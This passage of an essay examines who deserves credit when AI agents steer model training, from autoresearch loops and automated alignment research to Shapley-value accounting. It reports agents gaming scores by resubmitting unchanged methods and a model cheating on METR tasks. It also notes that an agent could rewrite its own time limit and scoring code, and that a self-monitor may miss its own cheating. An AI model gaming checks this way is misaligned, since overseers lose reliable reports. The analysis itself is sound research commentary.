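The team tested this control in two experiments. Both fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model from 2019, on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

| Controller | Run left alone | Controlled run | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human expert | rate starts at 0.00001 and falls steadily to zero | the expert adjusts the rate while watching the loss | lower validation loss with the expert |
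| OpenAI's o4-mini model | rate stays at 0.005, which is far too high | the agent doubles, halves or keeps the rate | the agent lowers the rate and training recovers |

Zhang and colleagues published loss curves without stating the final losses or the number of runs and seeds. The two experiments also began with different problems, so they can't show whether the agent did better or worse than the expert.

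Both comparisons are easy tests of the agent. A short sweep might have found a fixed schedule as good as the expert's. The agent started at 500 times the other experiment's learning rate. Halving the rate nine times would close that gap, and the supervisor in the worked example could have done that without a language model. The agent's most obvious advantage over that supervisor is that it can also double the rate, so it could undo a halving caused by a false alarm.

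The agent's prompt instructs it to minimize the final validation loss. Rewriting that instruction changes the agent's goal, but the update rule still reduces the training loss.

Halving the learning rate at step 500 has the same effect on the weights whether the expert or the agent does it. But handing the repair to software moves it from the organisation to the pipeline, as with K2-Horizon's rollbacks.

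A third experiment changed the training data for NeuralOS, a model that imitates a computer's operating system by predicting the next image on the screen. Over 14 days, the team collected 746 sequences of real use from its website and fed them into an ongoing fine-tuning run. The model had usually failed to open the Firefox browser, but it usually succeeded after the new data was added. An agent that controls the data could change what a model learns, as well as whether the run converges.

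### Karpathy's autoresearch loop

Autoresearch, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in 2026, gives an agent control of almost the whole training program. It consists mainly of three files:

- `prepare.py` downloads the data, builds the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens) and computes the score. The agent must not change it.
- `train.py` contains the network, the update rule and the training loop. The agent edits it.
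- `program.md` contains the agent's instructions. A person edits it.

The agent then repeats a short cycle:

1. It edits `train.py`, for example by changing the network's design, the batch size or the update rule.
2. It trains a small language model for five minutes, not counting startup.
3. It reads the model's score on held-out text.
4. It keeps the edit if the score has improved.

Karpathy's announcement, which Garry's List reprints, describes the kept edits as a growing series of saved versions of the training code.

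The score is the number of bits the model needs, on average, to encode each byte of text:

bits per byte = loss per token / (ln 2 × average bytes per token)

Lower bits per byte is better. Dividing by bytes allows a fair comparison of models with different vocabularies. For example, a loss of 3.0 with four-byte tokens gives 1.08 bits per byte, while a loss of 3.5 with five-byte tokens gives 1.01. The second model is better even though its loss per token is higher.

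The time limit affects which recipe wins. A larger network completes fewer steps in five minutes, so it may lose to a smaller one that it would beat after a day. If Karpathy had allowed an hour, the same agent might have chosen a different design.

Luck also affects which edits the loop keeps. Suppose the agent tries 100 edits that have no effect, with one run each, and the scores vary only by chance. Counting the unedited run as the first, the kth run has a 1/k chance of being the best so far. The loop would therefore keep about four of these edits on average (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/101).

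In one trial lasting roughly 48 hours, the agent reportedly found about 20 improvements on a 12-layer network. It could have completed at most 576 runs in that time, and luck alone would produce about six apparent improvements from that many. All 20 reportedly carried over to a 24-layer network, which is stronger evidence that they were real than their number is.

The agent's limits depend partly on whether it follows its instructions. The code that stops training after five minutes and calls the scoring function is in `train.py`, the file the agent is allowed to edit. An agent that ignored its instructions could give itself more time or report a different score.

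### Agents that optimize safety benchmarks

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) use a more elaborate loop with stronger checks. Their agents work on post-training, the stage after pretraining that shapes how a model behaves. The team chose ten unwanted behaviours, including deception, sycophancy and obeying instructions hidden in a document.

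For each behaviour, five agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 work in parallel on a small open model. An agent reads earlier results, proposes a training method and describes it in a short paper before seeing how well it works. After another copy of Opus 4.8 approves the code, the agent trains the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate program scores the result, and the agents share their scores and code. The search lasts up to 48 hours.

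For each benchmark b, the program calculates how much of the gap to a perfect score the method has closed:

closed(b) = (score(b) − baseline(b)) / (1 − baseline(b))

It combines three to five of these values with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together and takes the corresponding root, so a method gets no credit if it leaves any benchmark unimproved. For example, gains of 0.9, 0.3 and 0 have a geometric mean of 0, while three gains of 0.4, which have the same ordinary average, have a geometric mean of 0.4. The program also rejects methods that significantly reduce the model's scores in general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

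On all ten behaviours, the top method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. For comparison, 28 experienced researchers submitted 30 ideas for seven of the behaviours. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea but couldn't test and revise it, while the agents could revise theirs after every score. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so it benefits from luck in the same way as the best run in a sweep.

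In a separate test, new groups of agents each started from one human idea. They did about as well as groups that chose their own starting ideas. This suggests that the agents don't need a person to choose the training method, at least when people have already chosen the benchmarks.

### A research question without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on work that has no such benchmark. They used the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model that works with tables receives data unlike what it was given before.

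Each agent ran Opus 4.8, the same model Chen and colleagues used. It had six days, $3,000 to spend on model use, and additional money for GPUs. The team extended the deadline by 24 hours when the agents' own reviews still recommended rejection. The original papers' authors then graded the results.

The agents did the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, and one agent repaired four rented machines that kept crashing. Human help was mostly logistical, including a fix for a bug in the software that ran the agents. But the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

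One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small and weak experiments. Across fifteen rounds of review, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance, and they mostly responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. Their response resembles K2-Horizon's repeated resumes from step 200,500, when the run needed to restart from an earlier step. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

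The reviewers may have been biased, because they knew that an AI had written the papers and they had already chosen their own approaches to the questions. There were also only five runs, including two pilots and one repeat with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed in nearly all the same ways. But the reviewers' low scores are not the only evidence, since both papers also broke the conference's page limit despite explicit instructions.

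The contrast with Chen and colleagues' results is informative because both teams used Opus 4.8. In one project, a program scored each attempt, so the agents knew whether they had made progress. In the other, the agents had to judge for themselves whether a negative result meant that the idea was wrong or the experiment was too small. The projects also used different supporting software, so the missing score may not explain all of the difference in results.

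### What OpenAI and Anthropic report

*Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) describes the coding model as OpenAI's first to be "instrumental in creating itself". Researchers used early versions to monitor and debug the model's training run, track patterns in it and propose fixes. OpenAI says this greatly accelerated the work but gives no figure or comparison. The early versions also built tools to help researchers compare the model's behaviour with its predecessors', so people were still examining the results.

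OpenAI made a larger claim in July 2026, that GPT-5.6 Sol had post-trained a smaller model, Luna. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, a researcher gave Sol a short prompt, and Sol then found the settings, chose the GPUs, launched the training script and checked that it was running properly.

Jason Liu, an OpenAI employee, later explained that most of the configuration already existed from Sol's own post-training. Sol adapted it for Luna, work that Liu estimated would otherwise have taken two staff researchers perhaps two extra weeks. This saved substantial time, but mostly in carrying out an existing recipe, as in OpenAI Five's rerun, rather than in finding one.

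OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) also reports scores on an internal index of AI research tasks, such as debugging research systems and improving another model. Sol scored 57.9%, compared with 41.7% for GPT-5.5. Sol's four listed component scores average about 47%, so the index must weight them unequally or include other tests. Terra, a cheaper model, beat Sol on two of the four components.

The share of OpenAI's research compute used to run coding models internally grew 100-fold over six months. OpenAI cautions that such figures alone don't measure research progress. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says none of the GPT-5.6 models reaches the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

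The outside evaluator METR also concluded that Sol does not enable fully automated AI research and development, R&D World reports. METR had trouble measuring Sol's abilities because the model cheated on some tasks. METR estimated that Sol could complete tasks about 11.3 hours long with a 50% success rate if those attempts counted as failures, and tasks more than 270 hours long if they counted as successes. METR considered neither figure robust.

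The Decoder reports that Anthropic says Claude can handle the incremental work between major paradigm shifts, and that people make only a single-digit percentage of the "directional decisions" in the company's research. The article doesn't explain how Anthropic counted those decisions.

Readers have some reason to be cautious about such self-assessments. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research and found that the evidence did not adequately support its conclusion. METR considered a staff survey weak evidence because of its size, its framing and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions. It also pointed out that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it, a possibility Anthropic had not accounted for in its argument.

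### When an earlier model does the repairing

In most of the earlier cases, whatever repaired a model's training was not itself a trained model. The Aurora watchdog, for example, is a short program, and nothing that happens to a model's weights can damage it. When an AI agent makes the repairs, this separation no longer holds, because the agent is also a trained model.

Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 post-train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Sonnet could create training examples but couldn't change the training method. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version, trained on about 2,400 examples, scored 65% on an automated audit of ten behaviours. The released Opus 4.8, which went through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

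The result has two important limits. The early version had already received some alignment training, so not all of that training came from Sonnet. Sonnet had also been trying to raise the score on the same audit that produced the 65%, so the best of 50 attempts probably looks somewhat better than it is.

During this run, Opus's weights change while Sonnet's stay fixed, so we can tell the two models apart. In Flint's terms, the duality is high. Over several generations the duality is much lower, because the model that one run produces may repair the next. Whether the people who trained Sonnet belong to the system depends on the period considered, as it does for the engineers who invented QK-Clip.

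With GPT-5.3-Codex, the agent helping with training and the model being trained are less distinct, because early versions helped train later ones. A fault in training could therefore make a version worse at diagnosing faults when there is one to diagnose.

A simple model shows what could happen over generations. Let e(N) be the size of some fault in model N. A share k of it passes to the next model through the repairer's work, and each round of training adds a new fault of size b:

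e(N+1) = k e(N) + b

Suppose b is 1 and the first model has no fault. If k is 0.5, the fault grows to 1, 1.5 and 1.75, then levels off at 2. If k is 1.1, it grows to 1, 2.1 and 3.31, and keeps growing. Tests can keep k low for faults they detect. k might be much higher for other faults, and the published studies don't measure it.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, worry most about faults of this kind. They consider a series of agents, each of which helps align its successor. They argue that even if no agent sabotages the work, some alignment research is hard to supervise, so its results could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. The developers would then be wrongly confident that they had aligned the next model.

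Using the same model to do the research and inspect it could add to this problem. In Chen and colleagues' main experiments, Opus 4.8 proposed the methods, checked their code and confirmed suspected cases of cheating. It found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of the 39, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. The true rate could be higher if the model fails to recognize some of the cheating it produces. Using another developer's model as the inspector, or having people recheck a random sample, would better show how much cheating the monitor misses.

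### Decisions that people still make

| Project | What the agent decides | What people decide |
|---|---|---|
| Interactive Training | when to change the learning rate | the available actions and the goal |
| Autoresearch | edits to the training program | the data, time limit, score and instructions |
| Chen and colleagues' main experiments | the training method and examples | the ten behaviours, benchmarks and banned methods |
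| Sonnet 5 training Opus 4.8 | the training examples | the training method and the audit |
| Sol training Luna | how to adapt the settings, and which GPUs to use | which model to train |
| Kirgis and colleagues' test | the hypotheses, experiments and paper | the question, the budget and the final grade |

Agents now make many of the decisions that OPT-175B's engineers made during training, and some that OpenAI Five's engineers made between versions. The people in the table mostly decide what counts as success, which strongly influences the outcome of training even if they never intervene in a run.

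Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* similarly says that Claude can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but is still far behind them in choosing goals. This is compatible with the single-digit percentage if the few decisions left to people are the most important ones, because a percentage counts choosing a batch size and choosing a research programme equally.

People also have to notice when the definition of success is incomplete. Chen and colleagues point out that their agents have nothing to optimize when a failure is too new or rare to have a benchmark. At OpenAI, it took user complaints to expose HH's flattery. An agent working only from the scores available that week would probably have chosen HH too.

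## Ways of dividing the credit among components

Update rules, monitors, engineers and AI agents have all helped training runs succeed. Flint thinks there is no general answer to which part does the optimizing. Other writers single out a part or a process, but they disagree about which. Removal tests, bits of selection and Shapley values are attempts to calculate how much each component contributed.

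### Crediting a single part

Flint compares the question to asking whether a planet or its star is doing the orbiting. He would drop the idea of an "optimizer" and ask only whether the whole system optimizes. In the Aurora incident, this rightly stops us from crediting the watchdog with the later fall in the loss. But it doesn't help an engineer who needs to know what the watchdog contributed in order to decide whether to keep it.

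Before dividing credit among components, we have to say which target the credit is for. In his reply to Flint, Filan says that a liver optimizes the body's balance but not its owner's income. Similarly, Aurora's relaunch program works to keep the job running, not to lower the loss.

A commenter on Flint's essay proposes crediting any object that turns its surroundings into an optimizing system for some task. This rule would credit an accounting program, because the program and an accountant together tend towards correct accounts. The commenter therefore suggests a stricter version, in which the system must still reach its target when the people in it behave differently.

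K2-Horizon's loss monitor passes the first version of the test for many spikes, since it returns the run to an earlier checkpoint without anyone's help. It fails the stricter version because, if the engineers had ignored the repeated failures near step 200,520, the run might have resumed from the same checkpoint indefinitely. But almost everything fails if it has to work whatever people do, because someone can always switch off the machines.

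The proposal also credits whichever component we happen to add last. If a training setup is complete except for electricity, adding a power supply turns it into an optimizing system, so the power supply gets the credit.

Flint liked the proposal but pointed out that a robot with a new goal in its memory is, strictly, a different object. AdamW's update rule likewise leads to different models depending on whether GPT-4o's reward includes the thumbs-up signal, so the proposal can credit only the rule and the reward together.

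### Engineers, roles and institutions

Some AI safety researchers worry that gradient descent could produce a model that is itself an optimizer, which they call a mesa-optimizer. One argument in that debate treats the engineers as another optimizer, one level above gradient descent. Even if gradient descent would almost never find a certain kind of model in a given setup, engineers who want such a model will keep changing the setup until gradient descent finds one.

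Marin 32B fits this description. Its loss spikes continued through several attempted repairs, until the engineers added query-key normalization. Anyone who had studied only the original setup would have underestimated what the project could do. However, we can't infer from putting engineers at the top how much they contributed, or even that they helped. OpenAI Five's engineers concluded that some of their changes to the learning rate had been a poor way to search.

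In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch (2021) looks for robustness in processes that continue no matter who carries out each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If someone wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It doesn't matter much who is in front. To keep one person away from the restaurant, it can be easier to persuade the whole group to go elsewhere than to persuade that person alone.

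Engineers did much of the work of restarting the training job for OPT-175B, while software did nearly all of it for Llama 3, and both runs continued. Someone or something had to restart the jobs, but no particular engineer was essential.

Critch focuses mainly on competition between companies. In one of his stories, companies automate their managers first, and in another they start with their engineers. People lose control in both, because competition favours the companies that automate more. He regards this competitive pressure as a control loop that keeps the process on course. He also thinks that explanations based on companies and on competition are compatible, much as chemistry and biology both describe the body. The first suggests changing each company's goals, while the second suggests reducing the pressure on all of them.

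There is less evidence for this at OpenAI than for restarts. The "Code Orange" memo shows that competition influenced the company, but nobody has replaced its managers to see whether their successors would make the same release decisions.

*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, Boyd and colleagues, 2019) warns against framing a system too narrowly. An algorithm can meet a mathematical standard of fairness while the institution using it still treats people unfairly. The warning matters for training too, because describing only HH's update rule and reward would leave out the decision to release it despite the testers' doubts.

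### Attractors and learning

A reviewer of Flint's essay objects that his definition isn't new, because dynamical systems theory already has the concept of an attractor, a set of states that a system tends towards from many starting points. Flint acknowledges the connection in the essay but says he had not yet found out whether the theory covers systems that settle along some dimensions but not others. The reviewer replies that this is also standard. *Defining optimization* accepts that attractors count as optimizers and treats agents as the more interesting kind.

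The reviewer's more serious complaint is that the definition leaves out learning. An agent can steer many different worlds towards its goal without knowing in advance which one it is in. The reviewer argues that if we ignore this ability, the risks of optimization include pandemics and runaway global warming, which need very different solutions than AI risk does.

The halving supervisor and Ashby's homeostat each belong to a system that fits Flint's definition, but only the homeostat can recover when someone reverses the direction of its corrections. It recovers by trying new connections, a crude way of detecting what kind of environment it is in. Its stepping switches deserve the credit for this, even though its magnets make the moment-to-moment corrections.

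Flint conceded part of this point when another commenter asked about black holes. He replied that a black hole in a galaxy does count as an optimizing system, and that his definition therefore isn't yet a very good account of agency.

Flint resisted the suggestion to replace the target set with a ranking of states from worse to better. A ranking can describe goals that have no end point, such as travelling as fast as possible, but Flint worried that one can always invent a ranking that makes a system look like an optimizer. He later became more open to the idea, provided there is also a way to measure how strongly the system narrows its possible outcomes.

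This worry hardly affects the algorithm boundary, because engineers choose the loss, which ranks the states, before the run starts. It does affect the organisation boundary, where we often have to infer the company's aims from what it does.

### Removing one part at a time

The simplest way to measure a part's contribution is to remove it and see how much worse the result is. This works badly when more than one part is necessary. A training run achieves nothing if either its GPUs or its update rule is removed, so each gets 100% of the credit and the shares add up to more than 100%.

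Assigning credit by removing one part at a time gives too little to parts that can replace each other. Suppose two relaunch programs watch the same job and either can restart it. Removing only one changes nothing, so neither gets any credit, although the job would fail if both were removed.

The Aurora setup is a milder case, because its layers of recovery partly overlap. Without the watchdog, the job would probably have hung until it reached its time limit, and the outermost layer could then have resubmitted it. If we measure a component's credit by what would be lost without it, the watchdog gets credit for the 21 minutes of training that followed the relaunch, not for the whole run.

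One of Flint's commenters considered a related shortcut, treating the part that can't withstand damage as the part doing the optimizing. A robot moving a vase can cope with a displaced vase but not with damaged code, so by this test the robot is doing the optimizing. But the commenter pointed out that a well-designed AI should survive the loss of a server and would still be the part doing the optimizing. Flint agreed that the shortcut is unreliable.

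### Bits of selection

*Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky, 2008) scores a result by how unlikely it would be to do as well by chance:

bits = log₂(1 / share of outcomes at least as good)

For example, the second-best of eight equally likely outcomes scores 2 bits, because a quarter of the outcomes are at least as good.

Keeping the best of N runs in a sweep makes any given level of quality at most N times as likely as it is for a single run, so the selection adds at most log₂ N bits, or 6 bits for 64 runs. If one run has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching some score, the best of 64 independent runs has a chance of about 6.2%.

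Training itself contributes far more. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) study Pythia 31M, a small language model with about 31 million weights. They estimate that randomly drawn starting weights have about a 1 in 10 to the power of 360 million chance of already making almost the same predictions as the trained model, which corresponds to roughly 1.2 billion bits.

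That figure is probably too high as a measure of Yudkowsky's bits. His definition counts every network that does at least as well, whereas Scherlis and Belrose count only those that behave almost identically to this one. Their method also tends to underestimate how many such networks there are. But even a thousandth of their figure would be 200,000 times the 6 bits from the sweep.

Bits don't measure importance, however. When OpenAI replaced HH with GG, it chose between two models. That choice was worth at most 1 bit, but it affected hundreds of millions of people. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) makes a similar point. A button that produces the best possible world scores vastly more bits than one that produces a taco, even though both are equally easy to press.

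The score also depends on the baseline we choose for what chance would produce. A fine-tuned BERT model is astronomically unlikely if we start from random weights, but much less so if we start from pretrained ones. The commenter who described the two buttons thinks choosing this baseline is the whole problem.

A commenter on Flint's essay describes another way to inflate such a measure. If a program always resets some variable to zero, making that variable larger adds possible starting states but no end states. AdamW's running averages depend less and less on their starting values as training proceeds, so including these averages in the state could raise the score without making the model any better.

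Yudkowsky notes that the amount of work a solution takes depends on whose work we count. The programmers of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, wrote the program once, but the program has to search for good moves in every game. Similarly, Moonshot's engineers invented QK-Clip once, but the rule has to shrink matrices in each new run that needs it. Adding the two together would mix the work of finding a method with the work of applying it.

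### Guessing the weights instead of training them

We can't work out from the 1.2 billion bits how to divide the credit within training. Replacing gradient descent with blind guessing gives some evidence, because anything guessing can also achieve is not unique to gradient descent.

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, drew random weights until a network classified every training example correctly. With very little training data, networks found this way were about as accurate on new examples as networks trained by gradient descent.

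Guessing quickly becomes impractical as the number of examples grows. If a random network had an even chance of getting each of 11 two-class examples right, finding one that fitted them all would take about 2,000 guesses on average, and with 100 examples it would take about 10³⁰.

Gradient descent deserves credit for finding weights that fit the training data, but perhaps not for the fact that those weights also work on new data. One explanation is the volume hypothesis, which holds that weights that generalize well occupy far more of the space of possible weights than those that fit the training data but fail on new data. Weights that fail this way do exist. The conference slides *Loss Landscapes are all you need* (2023) show networks that fit 11 training examples but get five test examples wrong, a result the researchers produced deliberately by changing the loss.

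Scherlis and Belrose credit the network's design with making simple and useful functions common, and the update rule with finding low-loss weights without favouring unusual ones. They tested part of this with image classifiers. One classifier, trained with an extra loss term that rewarded mistakes on a separate set of images, fitted its ordinary training data but generalized worse. By the end of training, the region of similar networks around it was also smaller, as the hypothesis predicts.

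*Neural Redshift* (2024) also credits the network's design. It reproduced Chiang and colleagues' result with a different loss, but could not do so with a network designed to have no preference for simple functions.

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, found that the division changes with the amount of data. Earlier experiments, which used datasets of different sizes, had given conflicting results on whether randomly found solutions generalize well. In networks with binary weights, gradient-based training generalized better than random sampling, but its advantage usually shrank as the training set grew. This gives some support to crediting the design when data is plentiful, though binary networks are very different from language models.

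### Shapley values

Shapley values, from game theory, avoid the main problems with removal. Imagine adding the parts one at a time and crediting each with the improvement it brings. Since that depends on the order, the method averages over every possible order. For n parts, the credit for part i is

φ(i) = (1/n!) Σ [v(parts before i, plus i) − v(parts before i)]

where v is the success of a given set of parts and the sum covers all n! orders. The shares always add up to the success of the complete system, minus whatever an empty one would achieve.

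In the earlier example of gradient descent on 5x² with a supervisor, let v be the probability that the run converges. Suppose the learning rate is drawn at random from 0.002 to 20, with every tenfold interval equally likely. Descent alone converges only if the rate is below 0.2, which happens half the time. Descent with the supervisor almost always converges, and the supervisor alone never does.

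If we add descent first, it brings 0.5 and the supervisor brings the other 0.5. If we add the supervisor first, it brings nothing and descent then brings 1. The averages are 0.75 for descent and 0.25 for the supervisor. Changing only the range of learning rates changes the split:

| Learning rates | Descent alone converges | Credit to descent | Credit to the supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 to 0.2 | 100% | 1 | 0 |
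| 0.002 to 20 | 50% | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.02 to 200 | 25% | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| 0.2 to 2,000 | 0% | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The supervisor's code is the same in every row, but its share of the credit depends on how often problems it can fix occur during the run. Any claim about a component's share therefore has to specify the disturbances.

We can also separate the supervisor's two actions, halving the rate and reloading the checkpoint. Starting from x = 1, the credit at three learning rates is:

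| Starting rate | Descent | Halving | Reloading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

At a starting rate of 0.3, descent and halving are enough. At 1, the run also needs the reload. Without it, x goes to −9, 36 and −54 while the supervisor halves the rate. By the time the rate is low enough, x is so far out that the loss stays above the supervisor's limit. The supervisor keeps halving, so the steps shrink towards zero and x gets stuck near 2.5.

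A part's credit can be negative. Suppose plain descent would reach the target, but false alarms make the supervisor cut a good learning rate so often that the run misses it. Descent then gets 0.5 and the supervisor gets −0.5.

The AlgoPerf results for Muon provide rough estimates of Shapley values. Dividing the calculations among GPUs improved the score by 0.017 before the engineers changed the hyperparameters and by 0.040 after. If both orders lead to the same final score, the new hyperparameters added 0.109 when introduced second and 0.086 when introduced first. Averaging over the two orders gives Shapley values of 0.0285 for dividing the calculations and 0.0975 for the hyperparameters.

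Averaging over all orders may not be fair. A supervisor has nothing to supervise until there is a training run, so we might exclude the order that puts the supervisor first. In the example with rates from 0.002 to 20, this would change the split from 0.75 and 0.25 to 0.5 each.

Dividing the credit this way also takes too much compute for large models. For OPT-175B, dividing it among the update rule and four other parts would require a result for each of the 16 combinations that include the update rule. At about a month per full run on 1,000 GPUs, this could take over a year, and with only one seed per combination, some of the differences between results would still be due to chance.

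Someone also has to choose how v measures success. At OpenAI, the A/B test that favoured HH made a positive contribution if success means user approval, but probably a negative one if it means following the Model Spec.
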